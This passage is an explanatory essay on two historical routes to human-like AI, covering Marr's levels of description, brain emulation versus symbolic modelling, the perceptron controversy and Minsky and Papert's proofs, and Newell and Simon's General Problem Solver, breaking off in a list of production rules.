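# Modelling the mind or copying the brain: two routes to human-like AI

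## Two levels at which a mind can be modelled

Human-like artificial intelligence is AI that resembles people in what it can do, in the mistakes it makes, or in how it works inside. Since the 1950s, researchers have pursued it by two main routes. Some write the mind's reasoning down as symbols and rules that a computer can follow. Others try to reproduce the brain, neuron by neuron if need be. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now lead the field but were built by neither route. Engineers train them on enormous quantities of text rather than writing their rules or measuring their connections in a brain.

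Each of the two older routes raises a longstanding worry. Someone might copy a brain without learning how it thinks, and a symbolic model might grow so large that its own builders no longer understand it. To judge either worry, we need to know the level at which a model describes the mind. A much simpler machine can show what it means to describe something at a particular level.

### A sum on a pocket calculator

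A level of description is a way of describing a system using a particular vocabulary. In the vocabulary of arithmetic, a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 turns a pair of numbers into their sum, 12. The same description applies to any other device that adds them, and to a person adding them with a pencil.

A second description gives the procedure. Seven and five make more than nine, so a 2 goes in the units column and a 1 carries over to the empty tens column. This description refers to digits, columns and carrying, which are not properties of the numbers themselves, since someone adding in Roman numerals would reach the same total without columns.

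The third description is electrical. The chips in the Sharp EL-8, a calculator from 1969, send each decimal digit as four bits, according to *Reverse-engineering an early calculator chip with four-phase logic*. In this code, 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. Adding them in plain binary gives 1100, which is not the code for any decimal digit. Decimal circuits usually correct this by adding six, which leaves 0010 (the digit 2) and carries a 1 to the next column. Each bit is a voltage on a wire. The EL-8's transistors needed a fairly high negative voltage to work, as Hackaday's *Reverse Engineering Silicon From The First Pocket Calculator* explains.

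All three descriptions fit the same event, but they are useful for different questions. Arithmetic explains why 7 + 5 and 5 + 7 give the same answer, and probing the wires would not. A nine-digit total causes trouble because the EL-8's chips pass numbers along eight digits at a time, although arithmetic has no largest number. If the display goes dark because the battery is flat, only the electrical description helps.

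### Marr's levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s after losing confidence that recordings from single neurons would ever explain vision. Marr (1982) argued in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as an example.

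The computational level covers what a device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register, for example, adds, and Marr derived the reason from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing; the order in which goods reach the till should not affect the total; paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together; and buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing. These conditions, he pointed out, define addition, and multiplying the prices would violate them.

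The algorithmic level covers the representation (how the device writes its numbers) and the procedure that operates on it. There is usually more than one option. Marr noted that most designers of pocket calculators accept less efficient circuits so that they can work in decimal throughout, while designers of general-purpose computers convert to binary and back. The implementation level is the hardware. A child adding from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, using neurons instead of transistors. Marr's more extreme example was a machine that two programmers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to play noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable method.

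The levels constrain one another only loosely, so understanding one does not mean understanding the next. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, knowing what a system achieves does not establish how it does so, because many procedures could produce the same result. The encyclopedia adds that a record of which neurons fired, and when, means little without a theory of what information they represent.

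Marr thought the computational level mattered most and that neuroscience had neglected it. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone was "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". He also criticised AI researchers, who had for too long treated a working program as a theory of the task it performed. Often the only way to find out whether the program could handle a given case was to run it. The worry that builders can lose their understanding of symbolic programs is therefore an old one, and Marr raised it as an AI researcher himself.

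The number of levels need not be three. Marr (1976) had used four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with a level for mechanisms such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the transistors. Some philosophers of science reject separate layers altogether and treat levels as simplified views of one integrated mechanism. Marr's own remarks give them some support. He observed that a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, and that this makes some algorithms practical in one and awkward in the other. Hardware therefore influences which algorithm is used, though it falls well short of determining it.

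### What a model keeps and what it discards

A symbolic model is a program that represents thinking as explicit symbols changed by explicit rules. It belongs at Marr's algorithmic level. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, use the example of addition, which can be explained by rules defined over decimal numerals, more or less independently of neurophysiology. A symbolic model of a child adding 7 and 5 keeps the numerals, the columns, the carried 1 and the order of the steps. It leaves out the neurons, so it would model a creature without neurons equally well if that creature added in the same way. Such models rest on the computational theory of mind, which Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, states as the claim that the mind is a computing system. The strongest form of the theory, the physical symbol system hypothesis, equates thinking with manipulating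 meaningful symbols according to rules.

A brain-level copy is a program or device that reproduces a nervous system's parts and connections. Most attempts are programs, but a copy could also be built in *neuromorphic* hardware, which is designed to work like nervous tissue. *Duplicating the Brain* mentions an ionic device that mimics signal processing in dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their input. Such a copy keeps the wiring and the way signals travel through it, but doesn't state what the activity is for. If the copied child can add, then carrying the 1 happens somewhere in the copy, but the list of synapses (the junctions between neurons) doesn't label that step.

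A brain-level copy also leaves out physical detail below a level its builders choose, and nobody yet knows what that level should be. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, list hormones, ion concentrations and glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons) among the details that might matter. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* treats the choice of level as a tradeoff between better performance and the cost of collecting the data and running the model.

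Similarly, an engineer could build a working copy of the EL-8 calculator by photographing its chips and rebuilding every transistor, without needing to know whether it works in decimal or binary.

### Simulation and emulation

The word "copy" doesn't specify how much of the original is reproduced. Zanichelli and colleagues use two stricter terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the system's internal chain of causes, down to a stated level of physical detail.

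A printed table of sums simulates the EL-8 calculator, at least for the sums it lists, while a model of every transistor emulates it. A program that adds by carrying falls between the two. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for physical detail, but the idea can apply to other levels if one specifies the level. In that wider sense, the carrying program emulates the calculator's procedure but only simulates its circuits. Similarly, a good symbolic model would emulate a person's mental procedures but only simulate their brain.

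Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would learn the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has built such an emulation. The reasoning still holds, because a diary contains far less information than a brain, and many different brains could have written the same diary.

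Zanichelli and colleagues also set an entry standard, the *minimal brain emulation*, to keep the word "emulation" from being used loosely. According to the accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the model must include approximately all the neurons, be constrained by an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, and run on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. Each neuron may be as simple as a single point without shape. Their threshold for "whole brain" has moved from 90% of neurons in the report to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website. A model could meet all these conditions and still predict the brain's activity badly, because the standard determines only whether a model is a candidate.

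### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit receives numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the total. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the output is useless. Training consists of giving the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, a vast number of times. For a large language model, the basic task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The units stand for neurons and the weights for the effects of synapses, as Greif (2019) explains in *Exploring Minds*, and some researchers have built such networks to study the nervous system. But the weights of a trained network come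 from its training data, not from measurements of any brain. Typical networks also have only one kind of unit, where a brain has many kinds of cell, and little or no representation of time, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues place those features at the pure-simulation end of their scale. Max Schons, who led their project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", since they replicate some human behaviour, but with a different architecture.

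### What "human-like" can mean

People who disagree about the best route to human-like AI often want different things from it. Greif finds this difference in aims as early as the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, whose editors put programs that behave intelligently in one part and simulations of human thought processes in the other.

The least demanding sense is sameness of ability, meaning that the system can do what people can do, by whatever means. The EL-8 calculator meets this standard for small sums.

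Making the same errors as people is a stricter test. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, so a system's mistakes are evidence of how it works. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because it did not fit how people perform in experiments. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in written text. People who can count to thirty do not fail like that. Yet GPT-4's probability judgements broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do, and language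 models share the human tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is agreeable. These scores are now dated, but they show that one system can be human-like in some of its errors and very unlike people in others.

Two systems can also be alike in their inner workings, but giving the same right answers is weak evidence of that. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the internals of three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a method called the "Clock" algorithm, which is broadly like adding five hours to seven o'clock by turning the hand of a clock. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) recounts an earlier finding that a network had learned to do modular addition by rotation about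 a circle. In modular addition, the count starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number, so if that number is 10, 5 + 7 gives 2. These networks and a schoolchild do closely related things at Marr's computational level but have little in common at the algorithmic level.

The choice of route depends on which sense of "human-like" is meant. Reproducing only human abilities does not require modelling a mind. Reproducing human errors requires something close to the procedure people use, and researchers can write a candidate procedure as a symbolic model and check it against people's slips and reaction times. A faithful brain copy would also reproduce the errors, along with everything else. If the inner workings should be human-like, the route depends on the level at which they should match. A symbolic model can match the steps of reasoning without simulating neurons, but only a brain-level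 copy can match the cells.

### Whose understanding?

Critics of AI often say that a system works "without understanding", and they may mean either of two things. One is that its makers lack builder's understanding, which is the ability to explain why the system behaves as it does and to predict what a change would do. Makers of trained networks admit to having little of it. Ku and colleagues write that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand", and Anthropic's researchers write in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that they do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

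The other objection is that the system itself understands nothing. The EL-8 manipulates voltage patterns that mean 7 and 5 to the person pressing the keys but apparently mean nothing to the machine. Philosophers describe this as a contrast between syntax, the form and arrangement of symbols, and semantics, their meaning. Some have not been troubled by the gap. John Haugeland's formula, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, was that if one takes care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. Others think this leaves out the hard part, which is explaining how symbols in a machine come to be about anything. This is known as the symbol grounding problem.

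A system's own understanding and its builders' understanding of it can each exist without the other. The EL-8's designers understood it thoroughly, although it understood nothing. A copied brain might follow arithmetic and jokes as well as the original person had, while builders who had traced every synapse by machine might be unable to explain even one of its decisions. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) defends the stronger view that a fine-grained enough emulator must have all the capacities of the original, including conscious states, though it concedes that the level of detail required is unknown. The worries about photocopying a brain and about overgrown symbolic models both concern what the builders understand, and proof that a copied brain understood every word it heard would still not tell its makers how it did so.

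## How the field divided between symbols and neurons

Both routes began with a mathematical model of the brain that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published in 1943. Every neuron in the model is a switch that fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once, unless an inhibitory input is also active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, or "or" if it needs only one. By joining such neurons together, McCulloch and Pitts could represent any statement of formal logic. The mathematician John von Neumann concluded from this that some network of these neurons can produce any behaviour that can be defined completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

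In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell psychologist who became the leading advocate of neural networks, pointed out a limitation of the model. McCulloch and Pitts had assumed that the structure of the network never changes, so it can remember something only by keeping impulses circulating in a loop, and it forgets everything if the activity stops. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested that a brain might overcome this limitation by strengthening the connection between two neurons when they are active at the same time.

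Researchers could draw different lessons from this work. One was that if neurons compute logic, researchers can study the logic and ignore the neurons. Another was to start with how a network changes, if experience alters its connections, before working out its logic.

### Specify the behaviour or specify the machine

According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working at the Rand Corporation, had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits in a computer could stand for features of the world as well as numbers, and that programs could supply rules for reasoning about those features. By 1956 they had a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. A later program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal and applied any available operation that would reduce the difference.

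This school worked from behaviour to mechanism. Its more psychologically minded members usually began by describing a piece of intelligent behaviour as accurately as they could, then wrote programs to reproduce it, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

Rosenblatt thought this was the wrong way round. He made two claims in a 1962 paper that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote. The first is that it is easier and more profitable to specify a physical system exactly and then work out how it behaves than to specify the behaviour exactly and then design a system to produce it. Starting from the behaviour makes sense only if people can say precisely what behaviour they want. Most of us recognise a friend's face at a glance but would struggle to define what we are recognising.

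Rosenblatt's other claim was about what a researcher needs to know. His rivals asked what logical structure a system must have to show some property X, while he asked what kind of system could *develop* X. He thought he could show, in several interesting cases, that a researcher can answer his question without answering theirs. Someone might specify a network and a rule for changing its connections, show it examples until it can tell the letter A from the letter B, and still not know what logical structure the task requires. This is close to the worry that someone might copy a brain without learning how it thinks, but Rosenblatt regarded it as an advantage because he expected to analyse the system once he had it.

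In his book, Rosenblatt called the two methods *monotypic* and *genotypic*. A monotypic modeller designs one particular circuit to perform a chosen function. A genotypic modeller sets rules that generate a whole class of networks, with much of the wiring left to chance, and studies what those networks have in common. Rosenblatt put McCulloch and Pitts in the monotypic camp even though their models consisted of neurons, so the dispute was as much about how models were designed as about whether they used neurons. He complained that monotypic modellers needed to start with a full description of an organism's behaviour, which nobody had for any species. Their circuits often required more neurons than the real nervous system contains, and some would fail if a single connection was wrong. Worst of all, analysing a finished circuit could reveal little that its designer had not put in.

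The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had objected to Hebb's theory on the grounds that, if chance wires each brain differently, no detailed model of the circuits could ever predict behaviour in detail. Rosenblatt answered with a comparison to statistical mechanics, which derives the orderly behaviour of a gas from the random motion of its molecules. He conceded that real brains must mix chance with precise wiring, in proportions nobody knew.

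His networks were simplified systems for discovering how organisation produces psychological abilities, and he expected to refine them step by step. He wrote that they were "not intended to serve as detailed copies of any actual nervous system". Most neural-network researchers of the period wanted either to discover principles of how organisation produces such abilities or to build useful machines. A map of one person's synapses would have helped little with either, even if somebody could have made one.

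### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt called his networks perceptrons. The typical design in *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) begins with a "retina" of points that are either on or off. Each association unit behind the retina receives signals from points scattered across it. Some of these signals excite the unit and others inhibit it, and the unit fires if the net signal reaches a threshold. The association units send signals to response units, which give the machine's answer. Learning changes the strength of the signals that the association units send.

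Rosenblatt studied several rules for making these changes. The best-known rule changes connections only when the machine gives a wrong answer. The trainer strengthens the connections from every active unit if the machine wrongly answered "no", and weakens them if it wrongly answered "yes".

A simple machine with two inputs can learn "or", which means it outputs "yes" when either or both inputs are on. Each input has an adjustable weight that starts at 0, and the machine outputs "yes" if the weights of its active inputs add up to at least 1. When we turn on the first input alone, the total is 0 and the machine wrongly outputs "no", so we add 1 to the first weight. The same thing happens with the second input, so we add 1 to the second weight. After these two corrections, the machine outputs "yes" for either input alone, "yes" for both together (the total is 2) and "no" for neither.

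Rosenblatt's convergence theorem generalises this. If some setting of the weights gives all the right answers, the procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's most effective critic, later recalled that he had not believed the claim at first but that it turned out to be correct. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable setting exists.

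The early demonstrations were modest. In 1958 Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer and showed it squares on the left or right of its field of view. It identified the correct side in 97 out of 100 trials. As Olazaran points out, the machine relied on how far the lit areas overlapped, not on their shape. It could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if both had appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation in print, along with slow learning, heavy reliance on a trainer and difficulty in separating a figure from its background.

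### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert worked at MIT, one of the main centres of symbolic AI, and both had worked on neural networks. Papert was a mathematician who had studied children's learning with Jean Piaget. Around 1965 they began circulating drafts of a book about the perceptron's limits, which they published as *Perceptrons* in 1969. Its mathematics covered perceptrons with only one layer of adjustable connections.

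One of their main examples was parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. With two inputs, the correct output is "yes" if exactly one is on, a rule known in logic as "exclusive or", or XOR. The little machine that learned "or" is already right in three of the four cases, but it outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. The trainer subtracts 1 from each weight to correct this. This returns both weights to their starting value of 0, and the same cycle of corrections repeats.

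More training would not help, and neither would a different threshold. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The four answers require the following:

| First input | Second input | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | no | 0 < *t* |
| on | off | yes | *a* ≥ *t* |
| off | on | yes | *b* ≥ *t* |
| on | on | no | *a* + *b* < *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is greater than 0, 2*t* is greater than *t*, and so is *a* + *b*. But the last condition requires *a* + *b* to be less than *t*, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

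A one-layer perceptron can overcome this limit if it has an association unit that fires only when both inputs are on and has a weight of −2. With *a* = *b* = *t* = 1, the total for both inputs is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the machine correctly outputs "no". Minsky and Papert proved that, for a retina of any size, computing parity requires at least one association unit that depends on every point. If each unit can only detect whether all the points in its own set are on, the machine needs a unit for every possible set, which means more than a million units for a retina of just 20 points. Machines whose units each depend on only a few points also cannot determine connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. An ordinary serial program can compute parity easily by going through the points one at a time and changing its answer whenever it reaches one that is on.

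These results are correct for machines whose association units are fixed in advance. They don't show what a network could do if it could also adjust an earlier layer to build the intermediate units a task requires. Such a network was hard to train because nobody had a satisfactory way to decide which earlier connections had caused a wrong answer. Rosenblatt's 1962 book included a procedure for passing corrections backwards, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that Minsky and Papert ignored it in their mathematical chapters. But the procedure relied partly on chance, and multilayer training remained an open problem for all the main research groups.

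Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had mistaken a provisional step for the finished work, and that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored. Neither side could prove its view of multilayer networks, and by then hardly anyone was left to investigate them.

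### Where the money and the students went

In 1958 the two sides looked evenly matched. Both had working demonstrations and made extravagant claims. Simon announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create", while Rosenblatt described the perceptron as the first machine capable of original ideas. After a Navy press conference that year, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron's descendants to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of their own existence.

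Funding soon separated the symbolic and neural approaches. Rosenblatt's support came mainly from the Office of Naval Research, whose grants were about $40,000 to $50,000 in the 1960s, according to Marvin Denicoff, an official there whom Olazaran interviewed. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. It provided about three-quarters of American AI funding for the ten years from 1964, and it concentrated the money on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. The symbolic researchers there, and their students, had privileged access to computers when few people had any. A neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964.

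Editors and conference organisers took sides too. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, their 1963 anthology, because they judged the progress "barely discernible". Ten years later, the organisers of the field's main conference refused papers on pattern recognition, the kind of task researchers had built perceptrons to do.

Many neural-network researchers had moved to other work by then. Bernard Widrow's group had built learning networks but had trouble with larger ones, and successfully applied its methods to antennas and signal filters instead. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for networks in 1966 and turned to Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic programs. Rosenblatt continued, and planned a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971, aged 43.

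Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that by 1970 brain simulation had shrunk to "a few lonely, underfunded efforts", while the symbolic side controlled the graduate programmes, journals and conferences. A few researchers, including Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson, kept working on networks through the 1970s, though Anderson had to rely on other people's grants. Symbolic AI had most of the money in this period, which does not fit the common belief, reported by Triple Ampersand (2020), that Minsky and Papert's book led to an "AI winter" with no AI research for a decade and a half.

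### The return of neural networks

Research on neural networks revived in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which became the manifesto of *connectionism*, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. They trained multilayer networks by back-propagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. The method needs units that respond gradually, because a small change in weight usually leaves an on-or-off unit's output the same, so there is no way to tell whether the change was in the right direction.

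The book sold 6,000 copies on its first day, and 30,000 were in print by 1988. Many of its readers were AI researchers frustrated by how hard it was to write down common sense as facts and rules. The connectionist Paul Smolensky said his approach had grown from an obscure cult into a movement whose scientific meetings resembled pep rallies.

*Parallel Distributed Processing* answered the problem of two-input parity with a small multilayer network that learned XOR in 2,232 training steps. Papert called the network "Exor" in an essay for *Artificial Intelligence*, the 1988 issue of Daedalus that also published the Dreyfus brothers' history. He thought that believers could point to its success and doubters to how laboriously it learned. Each half of the task, outputting "yes" for one of the two single inputs, was much easier to learn separately. Papert and Minsky had proved that the added difficulty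 of combining tasks could grow without limit for perceptrons, and he suspected that the new networks would also perform badly when enlarged. He warned that connectionist theory might be "built on quicksand". Later experience contradicted his suspicion about size, since the trained networks that now lead AI have billions of connections or more.

The new networks also raised the question of whether their makers understood them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to learn family relationships. Some of its internal units corresponded roughly to features people would use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no such interpretation. Teaching the network one more fact could change what some units responded to. Rosenblatt had said that a researcher could produce an ability without first knowing its logical structure, and Hinton's network suggested that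 the structure might still be hard to find afterwards.

The connectionists were not trying to copy a brain either. Papert observed that their models used biological metaphors but did not depend on technical findings in biology. But the Dreyfus brothers suggested that a network might generalise from examples as people do only if it shared the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain. It might also need human desires and a humanlike body, they thought. This was speculation that nobody could test in 1988.

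### Why the symbolic side won

Some researchers had moved away from neural networks before Minsky and Papert published their 1969 book, which is usually credited with proving that such networks could not work and justifying the decision to abandon them. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had moved on by the mid-1960s, and Denicoff told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Drafts and public debates had spread some of the book's arguments early, but the proofs covered only some kinds of network, so they could not have shown that every kind was hopeless.

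The Dreyfus brothers blame a philosophical tradition that AI researchers had inherited, running from Plato through Descartes, which held that understanding something means breaking it down into simple elements and stating the rules that relate them. Perceptrons did not fit this tradition because they were *holistic*: their knowledge was spread across many connections, and no single part had to mean anything by itself. There is good evidence that this bothered Minsky and Papert, who wrote in *Perceptrons* of their "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a "holistic" misconception that threatened to haunt engineering and AI.

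But a tradition more than two thousand years old doesn't explain why opinion changed between 1958 and 1970, since it was already in place when the Navy backed Rosenblatt and perhaps a hundred groups took up his ideas. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves say that prejudice is too simple an explanation, and their second one is better. Perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, which any child can do, while symbolic programs were proving theorems. Anyone who assumed that reasoning is separate from perception, and more important, would have concluded that the symbolic side was far ahead. This could have persuaded people who had no opinion about holism. The brothers were not neutral historians, however, as Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing against symbolic AI since the 1960s.

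Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read the proofs as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had become an established institution, with its own funding system and lines of authority. In his earlier thesis, he goes further and says that technical superiority never causes victory in a scientific controversy, because the controversy itself decides which side is superior. In his account, each side tries to gather allies and resources until the other can no longer answer.

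The evidence Olazaran collected does not support so strong a general theory. Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute group had strong reasons to want neural networks to succeed, yet both struggled to train multilayer machines. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research and defended him warmly, told Olazaran that building a large machine at the time would have been pointless. Rosenblatt's friends and enemies both recognised these technical difficulties.

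Olazaran's account is much more convincing about what happened next. A hard problem was still open, and the people who might have solved it had lost their funding, their students and their access to computers. Papert unintentionally strengthens this case by insisting in Daedalus that the influential new demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If so, slow hardware can't explain the long delay. Researchers still had to find a good training method, but a larger field would probably have found one sooner. On balance, technical failure had put neural networks in trouble by 1965, and the uneven distribution of resources made the trouble last for twenty years.

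Papert defended the book but admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind it and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money going to what they saw as misleading applications. He compared the popular story to Snow White, with neural networks as Snow White and himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her so that her sister, symbolic AI, could keep ARPA's fortune. He said they had brought back a pig's heart instead of hers, because they had shown only that one class of networks had serious limits. By his count, more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons could do. He and Minsky had asked which tasks suit which machines, and it had sometimes taken them years to prove or refute a single hunch. Researchers in the field wanted one mechanism for all intelligence and read their answer as a general condemnation of neural networks.

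Minsky had described his and Papert's motives more bluntly in 1981, before the revival of neural networks. He told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". His main regret was that the book was too thorough and left no easy problems for students. Olazaran suspects that the two men played down their part in the decline of this research after the revival. Still, the mathematics supports Papert's narrower reading of what they had proved.

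Papert did not expect either side to win outright, because he thought both were confusing levels of explanation. Symbolic researchers took rules that matched people's behaviour on logic problems and announced a unified theory of the mind. Connectionists went from experiments on a handful of simulated neurons to explanations of how people walk and think at the same time. Papert compared this to expecting a theory of how life began to explain why tigers have stripes.

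## How symbolic models of thinking work

After twenty years of writing programs that reason with symbols, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published the general theory they thought those programs supported. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

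The symbols in this theory are physical patterns, such as voltages in a chip or marks on paper. They combine into larger structures called expressions, which the system has processes to create, change, copy and destroy. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, which it can carry out. The system can also build any expression and store a practically unlimited number of them. A general-purpose computer meets this definition, but the EL-8 calculator doesn't, because it can only do arithmetic on short numbers.

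The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that symbols are *sufficient* for general intelligence, meaning that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show it. Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean roughly the range of intelligent action we see in people. The second claim is that symbols are *necessary*, meaning that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Either claim could be true without the other. If symbols are sufficient but not necessary, the right program could think, but brains might think in some other way.

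Newell and Simon considered this an empirical hypothesis, and they offered different evidence for each claim. For sufficiency, they pointed to programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and played chess well enough to compete with serious amateurs. For necessity, they relied on psychology, where symbolic programs had reproduced much of what people do when they solve problems. They also argued that the hypothesis had no serious competitor. They thought behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were too vague, and that neither had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This is the weakest part of their case because they did not discuss neural networks, though the omission is understandable given how few people still worked on them in 1976.

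The necessity claim is easier to test than the sufficiency claim, because a single intelligent system that doesn't use symbols would refute it. When a symbolic program fails, a defender of sufficiency can always reply that the program was too small or badly organised.

### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon thought that symbol systems solve problems by searching. On their account, having a problem means having a test for recognising a solution and a way of generating candidates. Checkmate is easy to recognise, for example, but nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves, so a player has to try possibilities. There are usually far too many to try all of them, and an intelligent system is one that tries promising ones early.

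The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw first developed in 1957, used a method called *means-ends analysis* to reduce the differences between its current situation and its goal, starting with the most important one. If it could not yet apply a suitable operation, it set a new goal of making that operation possible and repeated the method.

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) follows the program through a small logic problem. The program must turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using a fixed list of rewriting rules.

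| What GPS has | Most important difference from the target | Rewriting that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of an "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | "if" where the target has "or" | Change "if A then B" to "not A, or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

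In the second step, A is "not P", so the rewriting gives "not not P, or Q", and GPS cancels the double negative. Before finding this rewriting, GPS tries one that exchanges "or" for "and". But that one works only on an expression that already contains an "or" or a suitable "and", so GPS would first have to change the "if", which is the difference it was trying to remove. GPS drops any subgoal that is no easier than the goal it serves, so it moves on to the next rewriting on its list.

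Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so GPS also had a planning method. This method ignored details such as the order of the letters and the difference between "and" and "or", solved the simpler problem, and used that solution as a guide to solving the full problem.

The core of GPS dealt only with objects, differences and operators, and took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. Everything about logic was in a separate part of about 2,100 words. Another part, of 900 words, covered missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. These were the only two subjects complete in this version. For each, a person, not the program, had to decide what counted as an object, list the differences and rank them by difficulty. Describing a problem this way takes much of the intelligence needed to solve it.

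### Comparing a program with people thinking aloud

GPS was also a theory of how people solve problems. To test it, Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while they worked on logic puzzles of this kind, and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its own steps. In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), they went through one student's transcript almost phrase by phrase. Much of it matched the program's record. The student noticed a difference, looked for a rule that would remove it, found that the rule did not apply, and tried to make it apply. But he sometimes handled both halves of an expression together, while GPS handled them one at a time. He also went back to correct a step he regretted, which GPS could not do.

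This comparison is much stricter than checking whether the program and the student reach the same answer, because it also tests the order of the steps and the dead ends. But Newell and Simon acknowledged that many of the basic mechanisms in GPS came from studying such transcripts, so the test was not independent and some agreement was to be expected. People's reports also leave out whatever they do too quickly to notice.

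### Production rules

GPS had one method for everything, but people know many particular things about what to do and when. From the 1970s, symbolic modellers usually represented this knowledge as production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match what is in working memory, which holds the model's current goals and whatever it is attending to. A model of a child adding 27 and 15 might include these rules:

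- If the goal is to add a column and the sum of its digits is unknown, look up the sum in long-term memory.
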